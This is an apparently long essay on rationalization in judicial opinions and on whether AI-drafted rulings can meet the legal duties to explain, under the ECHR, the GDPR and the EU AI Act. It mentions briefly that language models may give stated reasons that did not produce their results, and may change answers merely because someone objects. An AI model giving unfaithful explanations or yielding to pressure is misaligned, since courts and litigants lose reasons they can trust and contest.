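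A biased judge may rationalize her decision without realizing it. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked students to rate arguments before and after deciding a libel suit over a message on an online investors' forum. The students' ratings were mixed before the verdict but shifted afterward to favor whichever side they had chosen, even on points that had no logical connection with each other. The result and the reasons adjust to each other until they fit, so it may not be clear which came first. Simon calls this coherence-based reasoning and thinks it helps explain why opinions in close cases sound so certain.

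People can even explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give the volunteer the rejected photograph, then asked why the volunteer had chosen it. The volunteers noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, many gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. These were quick choices with nothing at stake, and a judge who had spent a month on a case would surely notice if her clerk handed her an opinion for the wrong party. But the volunteers' explanations could be sincere and fluent without being true.

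### When an opinion won't write

Judges sometimes change their decision while writing out the reasons for it, so those reasons are not always rationalizations. In 1992, Justice Anthony Kennedy was drafting a US Supreme Court opinion that would have allowed a prayer at a public school graduation. He told a colleague that his draft looked quite wrong, changed sides, and wrote the majority opinion in *Lee v. Weisman*, which held the prayer unconstitutional. Patricia Wald, a federal appeal judge, wrote in 1995 that it was not so unusual for judges to switch their reasoning, or even the result, partway through a draft.

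Such stories don't show how often this happens, but Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested whether writing reasons first affected the decisions of serving Chinese judges. In one case, a poor man had accidentally hit someone while taking his pregnant wife to the hospital on a motorcycle. The law required him to pay full compensation, which he could not easily afford. Among judges who wrote their reasons before deciding, 24 of 37 ordered full payment, compared with 14 of 44 who decided first.

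Another of Liu's experiments resembled the one with the two generals. A woman chased the men who had robbed her and hit their motorcycle with her car, and one of them later died. Some judges also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken, which had no bearing on whether she had acted in self-defense. Among judges who decided right away, those who knew about the bribe gave her an average sentence of 2.04 years, compared with 0.74 years for those who did not. Among judges who wrote reasons first, the averages were 0.96 and 0.62 years. In a separate theft case, Liu told some judges about an earlier conviction that the law required them to consider. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote reasons first, so writing seems to have reduced only the improper influence.

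The groups were small, however, at about 25 judges each, and the evidence that writing weakened the bribe's effect was only marginally significant. A compulsory one-minute pause worked about as well, so the benefit may come from thinking rather than writing. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* describes another study with a similar result, in which judges who gave written reasons kept closer to legal rules and relied less on their own sense of fairness.

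Liu also points out that the federal judges in the war crimes experiment wrote their reasons after voting, when writing could no longer change the vote. Their silence about the generals is therefore weak evidence for the strong version of realism.

Delegating the writing removes this check. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that having someone else write the reasons reinforced the judges' biases. According to Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, a court in Shenzhen, China, already has the judge make an initial decision, a language model write reasons for it, and the judge revise them. She can still change her mind while revising, but she never has to find out whether she could have written the opinion herself. If the moderate realists are right, a ruling drafted this way is more likely to be a rationalization than one the judge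 writes on her own.

In appeal courts, colleagues also check a judge's reasoning. A judge writing for a panel of three needs at least one other judge to join her, and a colleague who sees a gap in the argument can ask for changes or write a dissent. The experiments did not test this, because each judge decided alone.

It is harder to show that precedent constrains judges. In the study of 299 judges, even a precedent on exactly the same facts had little effect. But that precedent came from the same court, not from a higher court that could reverse the judge. Much of precedent's effect also comes before anyone sues, because landlords can see which claims would fail.

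### What GPT-4o did with the same case

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Prompts designed to make it act more like a human judge failed. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the same strong effect of precedent, and no effect of sympathy, in 91 American law students.

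In this case, GPT-4o's decisions depended on the sort of thing judges cite in their opinions, while the judges' own decisions did not. A defender of AI judges could claim that GPT-4o did better, though each precedent left room for argument and a good judge might have had sound reasons not to follow it. Posner himself asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. The case was also a lightly disguised version of a real one, *Prosecutor v. Perišić*, which was probably in GPT-4o's training data.

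GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, summarizes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described further experiments. One tested how AI models and human judges decide which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without error, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes. But the way someone presents a case can still affect newer models, as Basu and Chakraborty found with GPT-5.2.

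Posner suggests that models learn the "official story" of law, because their training includes published opinions but not the other influences on the judges who wrote them. GPT-4o may have ignored sympathy because those judges rarely acknowledged it in their opinions. Posner also says it isn't clear that an AI's stated reasons motivated its decision. As the faithfulness tests show, a model that responds to precedent may still give reasons that did not affect the result.

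### Whether machines should get the same acceptance

The realist reply to critics of AI judges is that human opinions are rationalizations too, and people accept them as justifications anyway. On this view, people should also accept a machine's opinion, even if its reasons did not produce its result.

The evidence only partly supports the first premise. Judges leave some influences out of their opinions, and they often begin with a hunch, but writing the opinion sometimes changes the result. For the comparison to be fair, a machine's reasons would need the same chance to change its result. They would have that chance in Volokh's design, because the program writes an argument for each side before choosing. A model that receives the result in its prompt, as in Shenzhen, can only supply reasons for it.

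The law gives the second premise some support. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that litigants should not have questioned a cabinet secretary about how he reached a decision, just as they could not question a judge. But people accept a ruling less calmly once they learn that something improper produced it. In 2007, the Virginia Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull from office partly because he had tossed a coin to settle a dispute over Christmas visits with a child. People who accept an opinion seem to presume that its reasons influenced the result.

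Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people may accept human rationalizations only for lack of an alternative. Someone who takes the realists seriously could instead demand more of human judges, such as writing their reasons before they vote.

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often hold machines to a double standard. People ask a judge what she believed and why it supports her ruling, not what her neurons were doing, and Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of this kind should generally be enough from a machine too. This is fair if a machine's stated reasons predict its behavior about as well as a judge's predict hers, but nobody has measured both well enough to compare them. There are also practical reasons to ask more of a machine, because a court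 can test it by rerunning cases and a single fault could affect thousands of rulings.

Some differences between judges and machines may remain even if the realist reply is right. Colleagues can question a judge before she rules. They can also question a model for as long as they like and have other models criticize its draft. But a model may change its answer merely because someone objects, as some did when Suttle and Lillis showed them only one side's argument. Copies of the same model are also likely to miss the same mistakes. A court could instead give votes to a panel of different models, which would be closer to what human colleagues do, provided that the models disagree when one of them is wrong.

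A judge also builds up a public record. Over twenty years, lawyers may notice that Judge Baker favors tenants in close cases, whatever reasons she gives in her opinions. A machine could have a more complete record than any judge if the court kept and published every prompt, draft and ruling, with private details removed. But one version's record may be a poor guide to the next version's behavior. To build a record as long as Baker's, a court would have to keep using the same version for twenty years, and its supplier would have to allow that.

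A judge who gives reasons commits to applying them in later cases and answering for them, and this is the difference between judges and machines that is hardest to remove. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares precedent to a model's training data, since past examples guide and constrain new decisions in both. But training data does not oblige a model to follow a particular ruling or explain why it won't. A court can take on that obligation by adopting the model's reasons, but the commitment then belongs to the court.

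Precedent barely affected judges in the lab, which a realist might take as evidence that human commitment means little. But those judges were reading other people's decisions and knew that nobody would ever quote their own reasons back to them, so the result doesn't show whether judges stick to reasons they have given themselves. Researchers could test that by asking the same judges to decide a similar case a month later and reminding half of them of what they had written. If the reminder made no difference, commitment would be a weaker reason to prefer human judges.

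## What the law requires an explanation to contain

A court that adopts a model's reasons takes on the same duties as any court that gives reasons. Companies and officials who let software make decisions about people have separate duties, and some must reveal more about the software than a judge has to reveal about her own thinking. Most of these rules are older than AI-drafted rulings, so lawyers often have to infer how the rules apply to them.

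### Judgments under the European Convention

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a fair hearing before a tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights treats reasons as part of a fair hearing, although the article doesn't mention them. The court that decides a case must therefore give the parties reasons for its decision.

*Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994) shows how much detail the Strasbourg court expects. In 1988 a landlord sued to evict Ruiz Torija from a bar he rented in Madrid because he had installed gaming machines that belonged to someone else. Ruiz Torija argued that this didn't break the lease and that the landlord had missed a 15-year deadline for suing. He won, but an appeal court reversed the decision without mentioning the deadline. The Strasbourg judges found a violation of Article 6 by eight votes to one. They accepted that a court need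 not answer every argument in detail. But the deadline argument, if correct, would have defeated the landlord's claim, and it was separate from the question of whether the machines broke the lease, so it needed an express reply. Without one, nobody could tell whether the appeal judges had rejected the argument or overlooked it.

The Strasbourg judges did not consider whether the deadline argument had merit, and they refused to speculate about who would have won. They applied the same rule in a later Spanish tax case, which ECHR Case Law summarizes in *Lack of reasoning of a tax court regarding the basic claim*.

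Lawyers could use this rule to check an AI-drafted ruling. Suppose the tenant argues that the landlord missed the legal deadline for listing his deductions and so must return the whole deposit. A ruling for the landlord with three polished pages about paint and no mention of the deadline would probably violate Article 6. A much shorter ruling that deals with the deadline in two sentences might be enough.

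Juries are an exception. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu), the Strasbourg court held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. A Belgian jury had convicted Taxquet of murdering a politician. Only four of the 32 questions it answered concerned him, and it answered "yes" to each. The questions were the same for all eight defendants and mentioned no facts specific to Taxquet. Clear directions from the judge, precise questions and a right of appeal can all help make a verdict understandable. Taxquet did not have enough of these safeguards, so the court found that Belgium had violated Article 6. It had earlier accepted a French jury's verdict against Maurice Papon because that jury had answered 768 precise questions.

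A sufficient explanation can sometimes be spread across several documents. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), another jury case, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. An earlier panel had reached the same result because, according to Lexploria's summary, the questions to the jury, the judgment on the sentence and a later appeal ruling together let the defendant understand her conviction.

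The Strasbourg court tolerates jury verdicts without reasons partly because countries have a legitimate wish to involve citizens in justice. AI rulings do not serve that wish, so the jury cases do not clearly justify an AI ruling without reasons, even if the surrounding procedure explains it. When professional judges decide, the court expects people to understand the result mainly from the written reasons.

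After an earlier ruling in Taxquet's case, Norway's Supreme Court required trial judges in exceptional cases to explain a jury's verdict, even though they had not taken part in the jury's discussions. Judge Jebens, who agreed with the result in *Taxquet*, doubted that such explanations reflected what the jurors thought. The same doubt arises when a model writes the reasons for a result that a judge has chosen. However, none of these rulings required proof that a court's stated reasons had produced its decision, so on the duty to give reasons, they fit the text view of justification better than the causal view.

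### The patchier American position

The US Constitution doesn't impose a general duty on courts to explain their rulings. Specific duties come from separate rules, statutes and precedents. Rule 52 requires a federal judge to state findings after a civil trial without a jury, but generally not when she decides a motion. A federal statute requires judges to give reasons for a criminal sentence, but in *Rita v. United States* (2007) the Supreme Court accepted a brief statement. The judge has to say enough to show an appeals court that she considered the parties' arguments and had a reasoned basis for her decision.

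The Constitution sometimes requires more explanation from officials than from judges. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an official who cuts off someone's welfare benefits after a hearing must state the reasons and the evidence relied on, but need not write a full opinion. A welfare recipient may therefore have a stronger constitutional claim to reasons than a landlord who loses $1,100 in small claims court.

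### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

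Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the controller (the organization that decides why and how to use the data) must provide. Only living people have these rights, so if an online service used software to decide the deposit dispute, the tenant could ask for this information, but a property company on the other side could not.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. The EU's Court of Justice decided in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the automated decision. This happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By analogy, if a judge draws strongly on a model's proposed ruling, the proposal might count as the decision even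 though she signs the ruling. The analogy may not hold, because *SCHUFA* was about lenders and credit scores, and a judge has her own legal duty to decide the case.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" is. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little except that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good.

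The court held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it reached the result, so that she can challenge it. Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could follow either. The company can't excuse itself by saying the calculation is complicated.

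The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the deposit case, an online service might tell the tenant that she would have lost the money if she had stayed for two months instead of several years. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's requirements as the standard.

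The word "actually" makes this duty stricter than the one in *Ruiz Torija*. If the assessment that Dun & Bradstreet described to CK differed from the one that led to her refusal, the company has to explain how it reached the real result, and a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. The duty therefore requires something close to faithfulness, and a language model's account of its own reasoning may not be faithful enough.

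In American debates, *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) uses the term "aligned explanation" for a justification that matches how the decision-maker reached the result. Cox argues that even honest judges who know their own reasons often fail to give one, because they may be unsure what they ought to do. Suppose a judge thinks a strict reading of the deposit statute is slightly more likely to be right, but that ruling for the landlord would be a serious injustice if that reading is wrong. She might reasonably rule for the tenant to avoid the worse mistake, yet her opinion would probably defend the looser reading as though she had no doubts. Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives no advantage to human judges. That is a fair reply to people who prefer human judges on this ground, but it wouldn't help Dun & Bradstreet, which must meet the GDPR's standard whether or not judges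 could.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally refused access when it would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that this conflicts with the GDPR, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

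These rights are weaker against courts. The GDPR applies in principle to civil courts that handle personal data, but data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. National laws may also restrict the rights in order to protect judicial independence and court proceedings. Criminal courts mostly come under a separate directive. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply when a judge really reconsiders a model's proposal.

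### The EU AI Act and its delayed rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The same applies to similar uses in arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution. According to Recital 61, part of the Act's introduction, AI may support judges but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital alone cannot create a ban.

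The listing does not include purely administrative work such as removing names from judgments. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* cites a count of 125 AI and other digital justice tools in use or under test in Europe, many of which may do this kind of work. The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only improve the result of work that a human has already finished. A supplier might claim this exemption for a tool that writes up a result the judge has already chosen. The claim would be weak, because a judge who still owes the parties reasons has not finished her work. Paul, Weiss described the reforms in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, after the final text appeared in July 2026. At that point, the European Commission had published only draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

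Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision relies on a listed high-risk system, significantly affects them, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer, the organization using the system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Here the deployer would be the court. According to *EU AI Act Article 86* on the website agentliability-eu, the supplier does not have to answer these requests but must give the deployer the information it needs to do so. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

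It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The amended text, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, does not postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rule that classifies a court's system as high-risk.

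The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they are already on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. Read literally, this means a court using a drafting tool today owes nobody an Article 86 explanation. A tenant could reply that the Act already lists such tools by name and that the EU deliberately left Article 86 out of the delay. She would probably lose, though the text leaves some room for argument. For now, her strongest claim against a court that uses AI is still the older right to reasons under Article 6 of the Convention.

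### What courts have accepted from official algorithms

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, which rated him a high risk. The developer treated its scoring method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court also required future reports to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies had found the scores may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants.

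Loomis could correct a wrong date in his criminal record, but he could not find out how much the date mattered. The warnings have a similar weakness, since a judge who reads them learns that she should be careful but not how far the score might be wrong. Requiring the judge to give independent reasons for the sentence may be more useful, because an appeal court can review those reasons without understanding COMPAS.

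A defendant must at least be allowed to see the risk assessment a court uses in his case. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* describes *Kansas v. Walls* (2017), in which a trial court used a risk assessment to set the conditions of a man's probation but would not let him see all of it. A Kansas appeal court held that this violated his right to due process because he could not challenge mistakes in the assessment, a problem that giving him the full assessment would have solved.

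In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), general information was not enough. The school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their students' test results, and it could fire those with low scores. The company kept its calculations secret, and the teachers could not reproduce their scores. A federal judge ruled that their due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. He did not order the company to reveal its calculations, since the district could stop using the scores to fire people. In a later settlement, the district agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify.

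Houston's teachers were worse off than Loomis in one respect, because a calculation error could cost them their jobs even if all the data was correct. The two decisions are still hard to reconcile, since a secret weighting error could also have affected Loomis's score, and he faced a prison sentence. Wisconsin's judges avoided the problem by treating the score as one factor among several, which is convincing only if the sentencing judge would really have ignored it.

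Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set a more demanding standard in several rulings in 2019. The education ministry had assigned teachers to posts using software that sent some of them far from home for no apparent reason. The Council allowed algorithms in general, but it required the ministry to disclose who designed the software, how they developed it, what data it used, and how it ranked the teachers' claims. The ministry also had to translate the technical formula into the legal rule it was meant to carry out, so that teachers could understand it and judges could review it. In December the Council added that a human must be able to check and overrule the software's result. It also rejected the suppliers' claim to secrecy, reasoning that companies accept the transparency that comes with public power when they provide tools for exercising it.

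Those rulings suit software that applies fixed rules, where a programmer can point to the line of code that ranks one teacher above another. They are harder to apply to a language model, because its developer may be able to describe how it trained the model but not state the rule behind a particular answer.

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge had consulted it in a case about whether an autistic boy's family had to pay part of the cost of his treatment, and he quoted its answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It held that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use it should disclose this and check its output. It also ordered the body that governs the judiciary to issue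 guidelines.

This standard depends heavily on whether a judge consulted a model before or after deciding. The Cartagena judge was open about using ChatGPT, but parties usually can't tell which came first. A court could keep dated copies of its prompts and drafts so that someone could at least check.

### Three kinds of duty

These laws and cases impose three kinds of duty. One is to give reasons for the result in the particular case, as in *Ruiz Torija*. The landlord must be told why he lost and be given an answer to any argument that could have won him the case. Article 86's duty to explain the "main elements of the decision" is of the same kind. A person can meet this duty without explaining how any software works.

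Another duty is to give information about the system, including whether a court used one, what it did and how it works. The warnings in *Loomis* give a little of this information, and the Italian rulings require much more. CK's right covers both this duty and the duty to give reasons, because the company has to explain its procedure and how that procedure led to her result.

The third purpose is to provide the means to contest the decision. This can require access to the file, a way to check a score, or a person with the authority to change the outcome. The Houston teachers lacked such means, some of which Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees. Appeals serve the same purpose, though how closely an appeal court will review a decision is a separate question.

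Meeting one of these duties does not make up for neglecting another. The landlord could receive the model's complete code and still not know why he lost. He could also receive excellent reasons without learning that the clerk had uploaded photographs of a different apartment. He could correct that mistake only if he saw what went into the model.

Fulfilling the duties also depends on different people. A judge can write reasons, and a court can release its file and give someone the power to reopen a case, but much of the information about the system belongs to its supplier. A court that wants to be able to answer the landlord's questions should secure a right to that information in the purchase contract, because the supplier will have much less reason to cooperate after the sale.

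## Whether an opaque system can meet those requirements

A purchase contract can only oblige a supplier to hand over what it knows, and the supplier of a language model may not know how the model reached a particular answer.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when the developer of COMPAS called its scoring method a trade secret. The second is technical illiteracy, since most judges and litigants could not read the code if they had it. The third is a mismatch between how machine learning computes and how people reason. An engineer can have every number in a model and still be unable to restate them as a reason like "faded paint is ordinary wear".

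A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, if necessary only to an expert who signs a nondisclosure agreement. It can deal with technical illiteracy by hiring someone who reads code, but neither step removes the mismatch.

A March post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, also treats a process as opaque when the person responsible cannot follow its steps in time to use the result. This often means weighing the value of the result against the effort of checking it, so a system clear enough for a judge with a free week may be opaque to one with forty bail hearings that day. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) adds that organizations using language models will replace steps that people could have followed.

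### One bail decision, explained four ways

Suppose a court uses software to recommend whether to release defendants before trial. The software adds 2 points for each missed court date, 1 for each prior arrest and 1 for being under 25, and it recommends detention at 7 points or more. Daniel Reyes, an invented defendant, is 22, has missed two court dates and has two prior arrests. He scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the software recommends detention.

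This is an inherently interpretable model, meaning people can read the whole rule and apply it themselves. Reyes's lawyer can redo the sum and object to the point for age. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 that society should use only such models for high-stakes decisions. Deeks (2019) reports in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that roughly forty jurisdictions had adopted or were adopting the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool of this kind whose risk factors and formula are public.

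Deeks cites work in which Rudin and colleagues used simple models to predict future crime as accurately as black-box models did, though she also repeats the usual objection that simple models tend to be less accurate. A more serious difficulty for courts is that someone has to turn the case into numbers first, and there is no established way to score whether a witness is lying. A language model can attempt that question, but it is not interpretable in Rudin's sense.

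Now suppose the score comes from a neural network. For people like Reyes, its scores happen to match the points table, but nobody has ever seen the table, so the court has to explain the recommendation from the network's inputs and outputs.

Feature attribution calculates how far each fact moved the score away from a baseline, which is often the average. For a simple sum of points the formula is

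a_i = w_i (x_i − m_i)

where w_i is the number of points for each unit of fact i, x_i is the defendant's value and m_i is the average defendant's value. (For a neural network, software estimates something similar by trying many combinations of facts.) Say the average defendant has half a missed date and two prior arrests, and 30% of defendants are under 25. The average score is then 3.3, which is 3.7 below Reyes's. His missed dates account for 3 points of the gap and his age for 0.7. His arrests account for none of it, because he has an average number of them.

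A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have received the loan if her income had been $40,000. With one fewer arrest, Reyes would have scored 6 and gone home. He would also have gone home if he had been 25 or had missed only one court date.

Both explanations are correct, even though attribution gives Reyes's arrests no weight and one fewer arrest would have freed him. Attribution compares him with the average defendant, while the counterfactual changes one detail of his own record. If the software instead used released defendants as its baseline, and they averaged one arrest, his arrests would account for a full point.

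Whoever chooses the comparison therefore has much control over the explanation. Deeks notes that a counterfactual explanation can describe the single closest alternative or several close ones. Several would be safer, because a supplier who could pick only one would probably mention the missed court date and not the age.

Finally, the court might have a language model write the opinion, which could read, "The defendant has twice failed to appear, and no condition of release would reasonably ensure his attendance." This is the only explanation that connects the facts to a legal standard, but it doesn't mention Reyes's age. A week later, a man of 40 with the same record scores 6 and is released, and the opinion in Reyes's case doesn't explain the difference.

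Researchers can also train a simple model to imitate an opaque one. Deeks describes a decision tree that copied a black-box model of diabetes risk and showed which factors it weighed, such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence. According to Cox, the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen object that such a copy only approximates the original, and that an exact copy would be just as hard to understand. If an exact copy did turn out to be simple, the court could use it instead of the original.

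### Matching the methods to the duties

A court can also disclose the records around a model, including its prompts, the documents it received and the results of any tests. Deeks's version of this disclosure, which predates AI-drafted opinions, covers the designers' aims, the type of model, its training data and how it performed on new cases. Adding prompts is useful because anyone can read them, and a clerk's prompt such as "detain him, write it up" would show that the model did not choose the result.

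The law may require reasons for the result, information about the system, or a means of contesting the decision. No method provides all three.

| Method | Reasons for the result | Information about the system | Means to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Gives the rule, but not why the rule is lawful | Full | Anyone can redo the sum |
| Feature attribution | Shows which facts mattered, but not why they should | Slight | Helps to find a wrong input |
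| Counterfactuals | Show what would have changed the result | Slight | Show which errors are worth correcting |
| Generated opinion | Full in form, but perhaps not the real grounds | None | Exposes legal mistakes, but not hidden factors |
| Prompts, sources and test records | None | Good, except for the model's inner workings | Expose wrong files and leading instructions |

A generated opinion could satisfy *Ruiz Torija*, but perhaps not the stricter rule in CK's case, because the reasons it gives may not be the real reasons for the decision. Counterfactuals might satisfy the rule in CK's case but not *Ruiz Torija*, because they cannot answer an argument. Suppose Reyes missed a court date because he was in the hospital. If the software has no place to record that, it will not appear in an attribution or a counterfactual.

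Cox describes a public benefits case in which an algorithm wrongly cut Tammy Dobbs's medical assistance in half because it left out one of her health conditions. The omission came to light only through a lawsuit. An explanation built from the algorithm's inputs would have left out the condition too.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base rights to an explanation on the value of contesting decisions. If explanations are meant to help people contest decisions, Reyes also needs someone with the authority to release him, and none of the five methods provides such a person.

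### A readable rule can still be a bad one

Suppose the points table also adds a point for owning a prepaid phone, because people who own one miss court more often. Reyes can read this rule and check his score, but he can't see why owning a prepaid phone should count toward jailing him.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, treat these as separate problems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and entangled for people to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can see the statistical relationship it relies on but cannot make sense of that relationship. People can already follow the phone rule, so publishing the points table does not address Reyes's complaint.

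People easily miss this distinction because they usually supply the missing reason themselves. Anyone can guess why someone who skipped court twice might skip it again. The most likely explanation for the phone is poverty. If so, the court has to decide whether the law allows it to detain people partly for being poor, and better accuracy figures would not settle that. A generated opinion has the reverse problem, because it gives a justification that anyone can assess, but the system may not have used the rule being justified.

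### Whether judges will ask

Deeks argues that judges should demand explanations of algorithms, and that these demands will influence which methods developers build. She wants courts to work out the requirements case by case, by asking whether an explanation helps to expose errors and bias and whether it suits its audience. A judge may want to know how a sentencing tool performs overall, while the defendant wants to know what would have changed his own score.

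Scholars disagree about how much American law already requires of government agencies. Deeks reports that Cary Coglianese and David Lehr expect that agencies can satisfy courts by showing that an algorithm works as intended and serves a justified aim. Danielle Citron worries that courts cannot review rules they cannot see. Deeks herself suggests that courts might defer less to an agency that bought its opaque system from a private company, because the expertise behind the prediction belongs to someone else.

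In criminal cases, the judge is often the one using the software. Deeks thinks judges will still want an explanation, because they have to give reasons for the sentence and may fear reversal on appeal. Deeks also hopes explanations will make judges less likely to accept a machine's recommendation automatically.

The record up to 2019 was not encouraging. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's justices upheld the sentence even though, according to Justice Shirley Abrahamson's separate opinion, they had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Deeks finds it puzzling that courts had not demanded more, and suggests that trade secrets, the newness of the methods and judges' lack of confidence all contributed.

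Language models weaken a judge's incentive to demand an explanation from an AI system. A judge who receives a bare risk score has to find reasons for relying on it, but a judge who receives a finished opinion already has written reasons to sign. A fluent explanation could also make the judge less suspicious. The losing side's lawyer or an appeal court is more likely to demand an explanation.

### Whether reasons on the page are enough

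Zerilli and colleagues would generally accept the same kind of explanation from a machine as from a judge. Courts have never inspected a judge's brain, and Crooked Timber adds that human minds are often opaque to other people and even to themselves.

Much of what makes legal reasoning good is visible in the text. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list what an AI would have to do, including applying the version of a statute that was in force at the time, separating the binding part of a precedent from passing remarks, and using the burden of proof correctly when the evidence is weak. A careful lawyer can check all of this without knowing anything about the author. They also require that the parties, appeal courts and the public be able to scrutinize every step of a decision, and they think current AI still has difficulty reasoning transparently.

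The opposing argument is that a fluent opinion can conceal the system's actual reason for its decision. The opinion in Reyes's case is accurate and legally sound, but it leaves out the point for age that put him over the threshold, so his lawyer has no reason to challenge it. Cox explains that such a gap also makes the opinion a poor guide to later cases and allows two people to be treated differently even when the stated reasons apply equally to both.

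United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* accepts that human institutions have always been opaque. It argues, however, that people can question and appeal a flawed human judgment, whereas a biased algorithm makes millions of decisions a day, too fast for people to challenge them. This is a good point about scale, but it applies less to a court that uses a model in a few hundred cases and allows an appeal in each.

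Written reasons are usually enough when the dispute is about what the law means and nobody contests the facts. But when the result depends on weighing risk or credibility, a competent writer could defend either outcome, so the court also needs someone to rerun the case with Reyes's age changed and see whether the result changes. The court can use that test without understanding the network.

### A judge who should not explain everything

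Cox argues that honest human judges also give reasons that don't match their decisions. The argument rests on normative uncertainty, which means being unsure what one ought to do even when the facts are clear.

In her example, a self-driving car is careering toward a crowded intersection. Turner, a cybersecurity researcher, saves the crowd by hacking the car and making it swerve, but it hits a cyclist named Primo, who sues. Judge Mann is considering two theories of how he should rule and gives each a 50% chance of being correct. Under the first, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a means of saving others. Under the second, public necessity is a complete defense. Under either theory, ruling for the wrong side would be an obvious and serious mistake.

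Unlike Judge Baker, Mann has studied the law before tossing a coin, and Cox thinks a toss is rational when the options are exactly balanced. Turner wins the toss. If Mann writes only that public necessity is a complete defense, he has a 50% chance of issuing the right opinion. If he adds that he tossed a coin, he is certain to issue a wrong one, because both theories agree that a coin should not settle the case. A judge who wants to do the right thing will therefore not mention the toss in the opinion.

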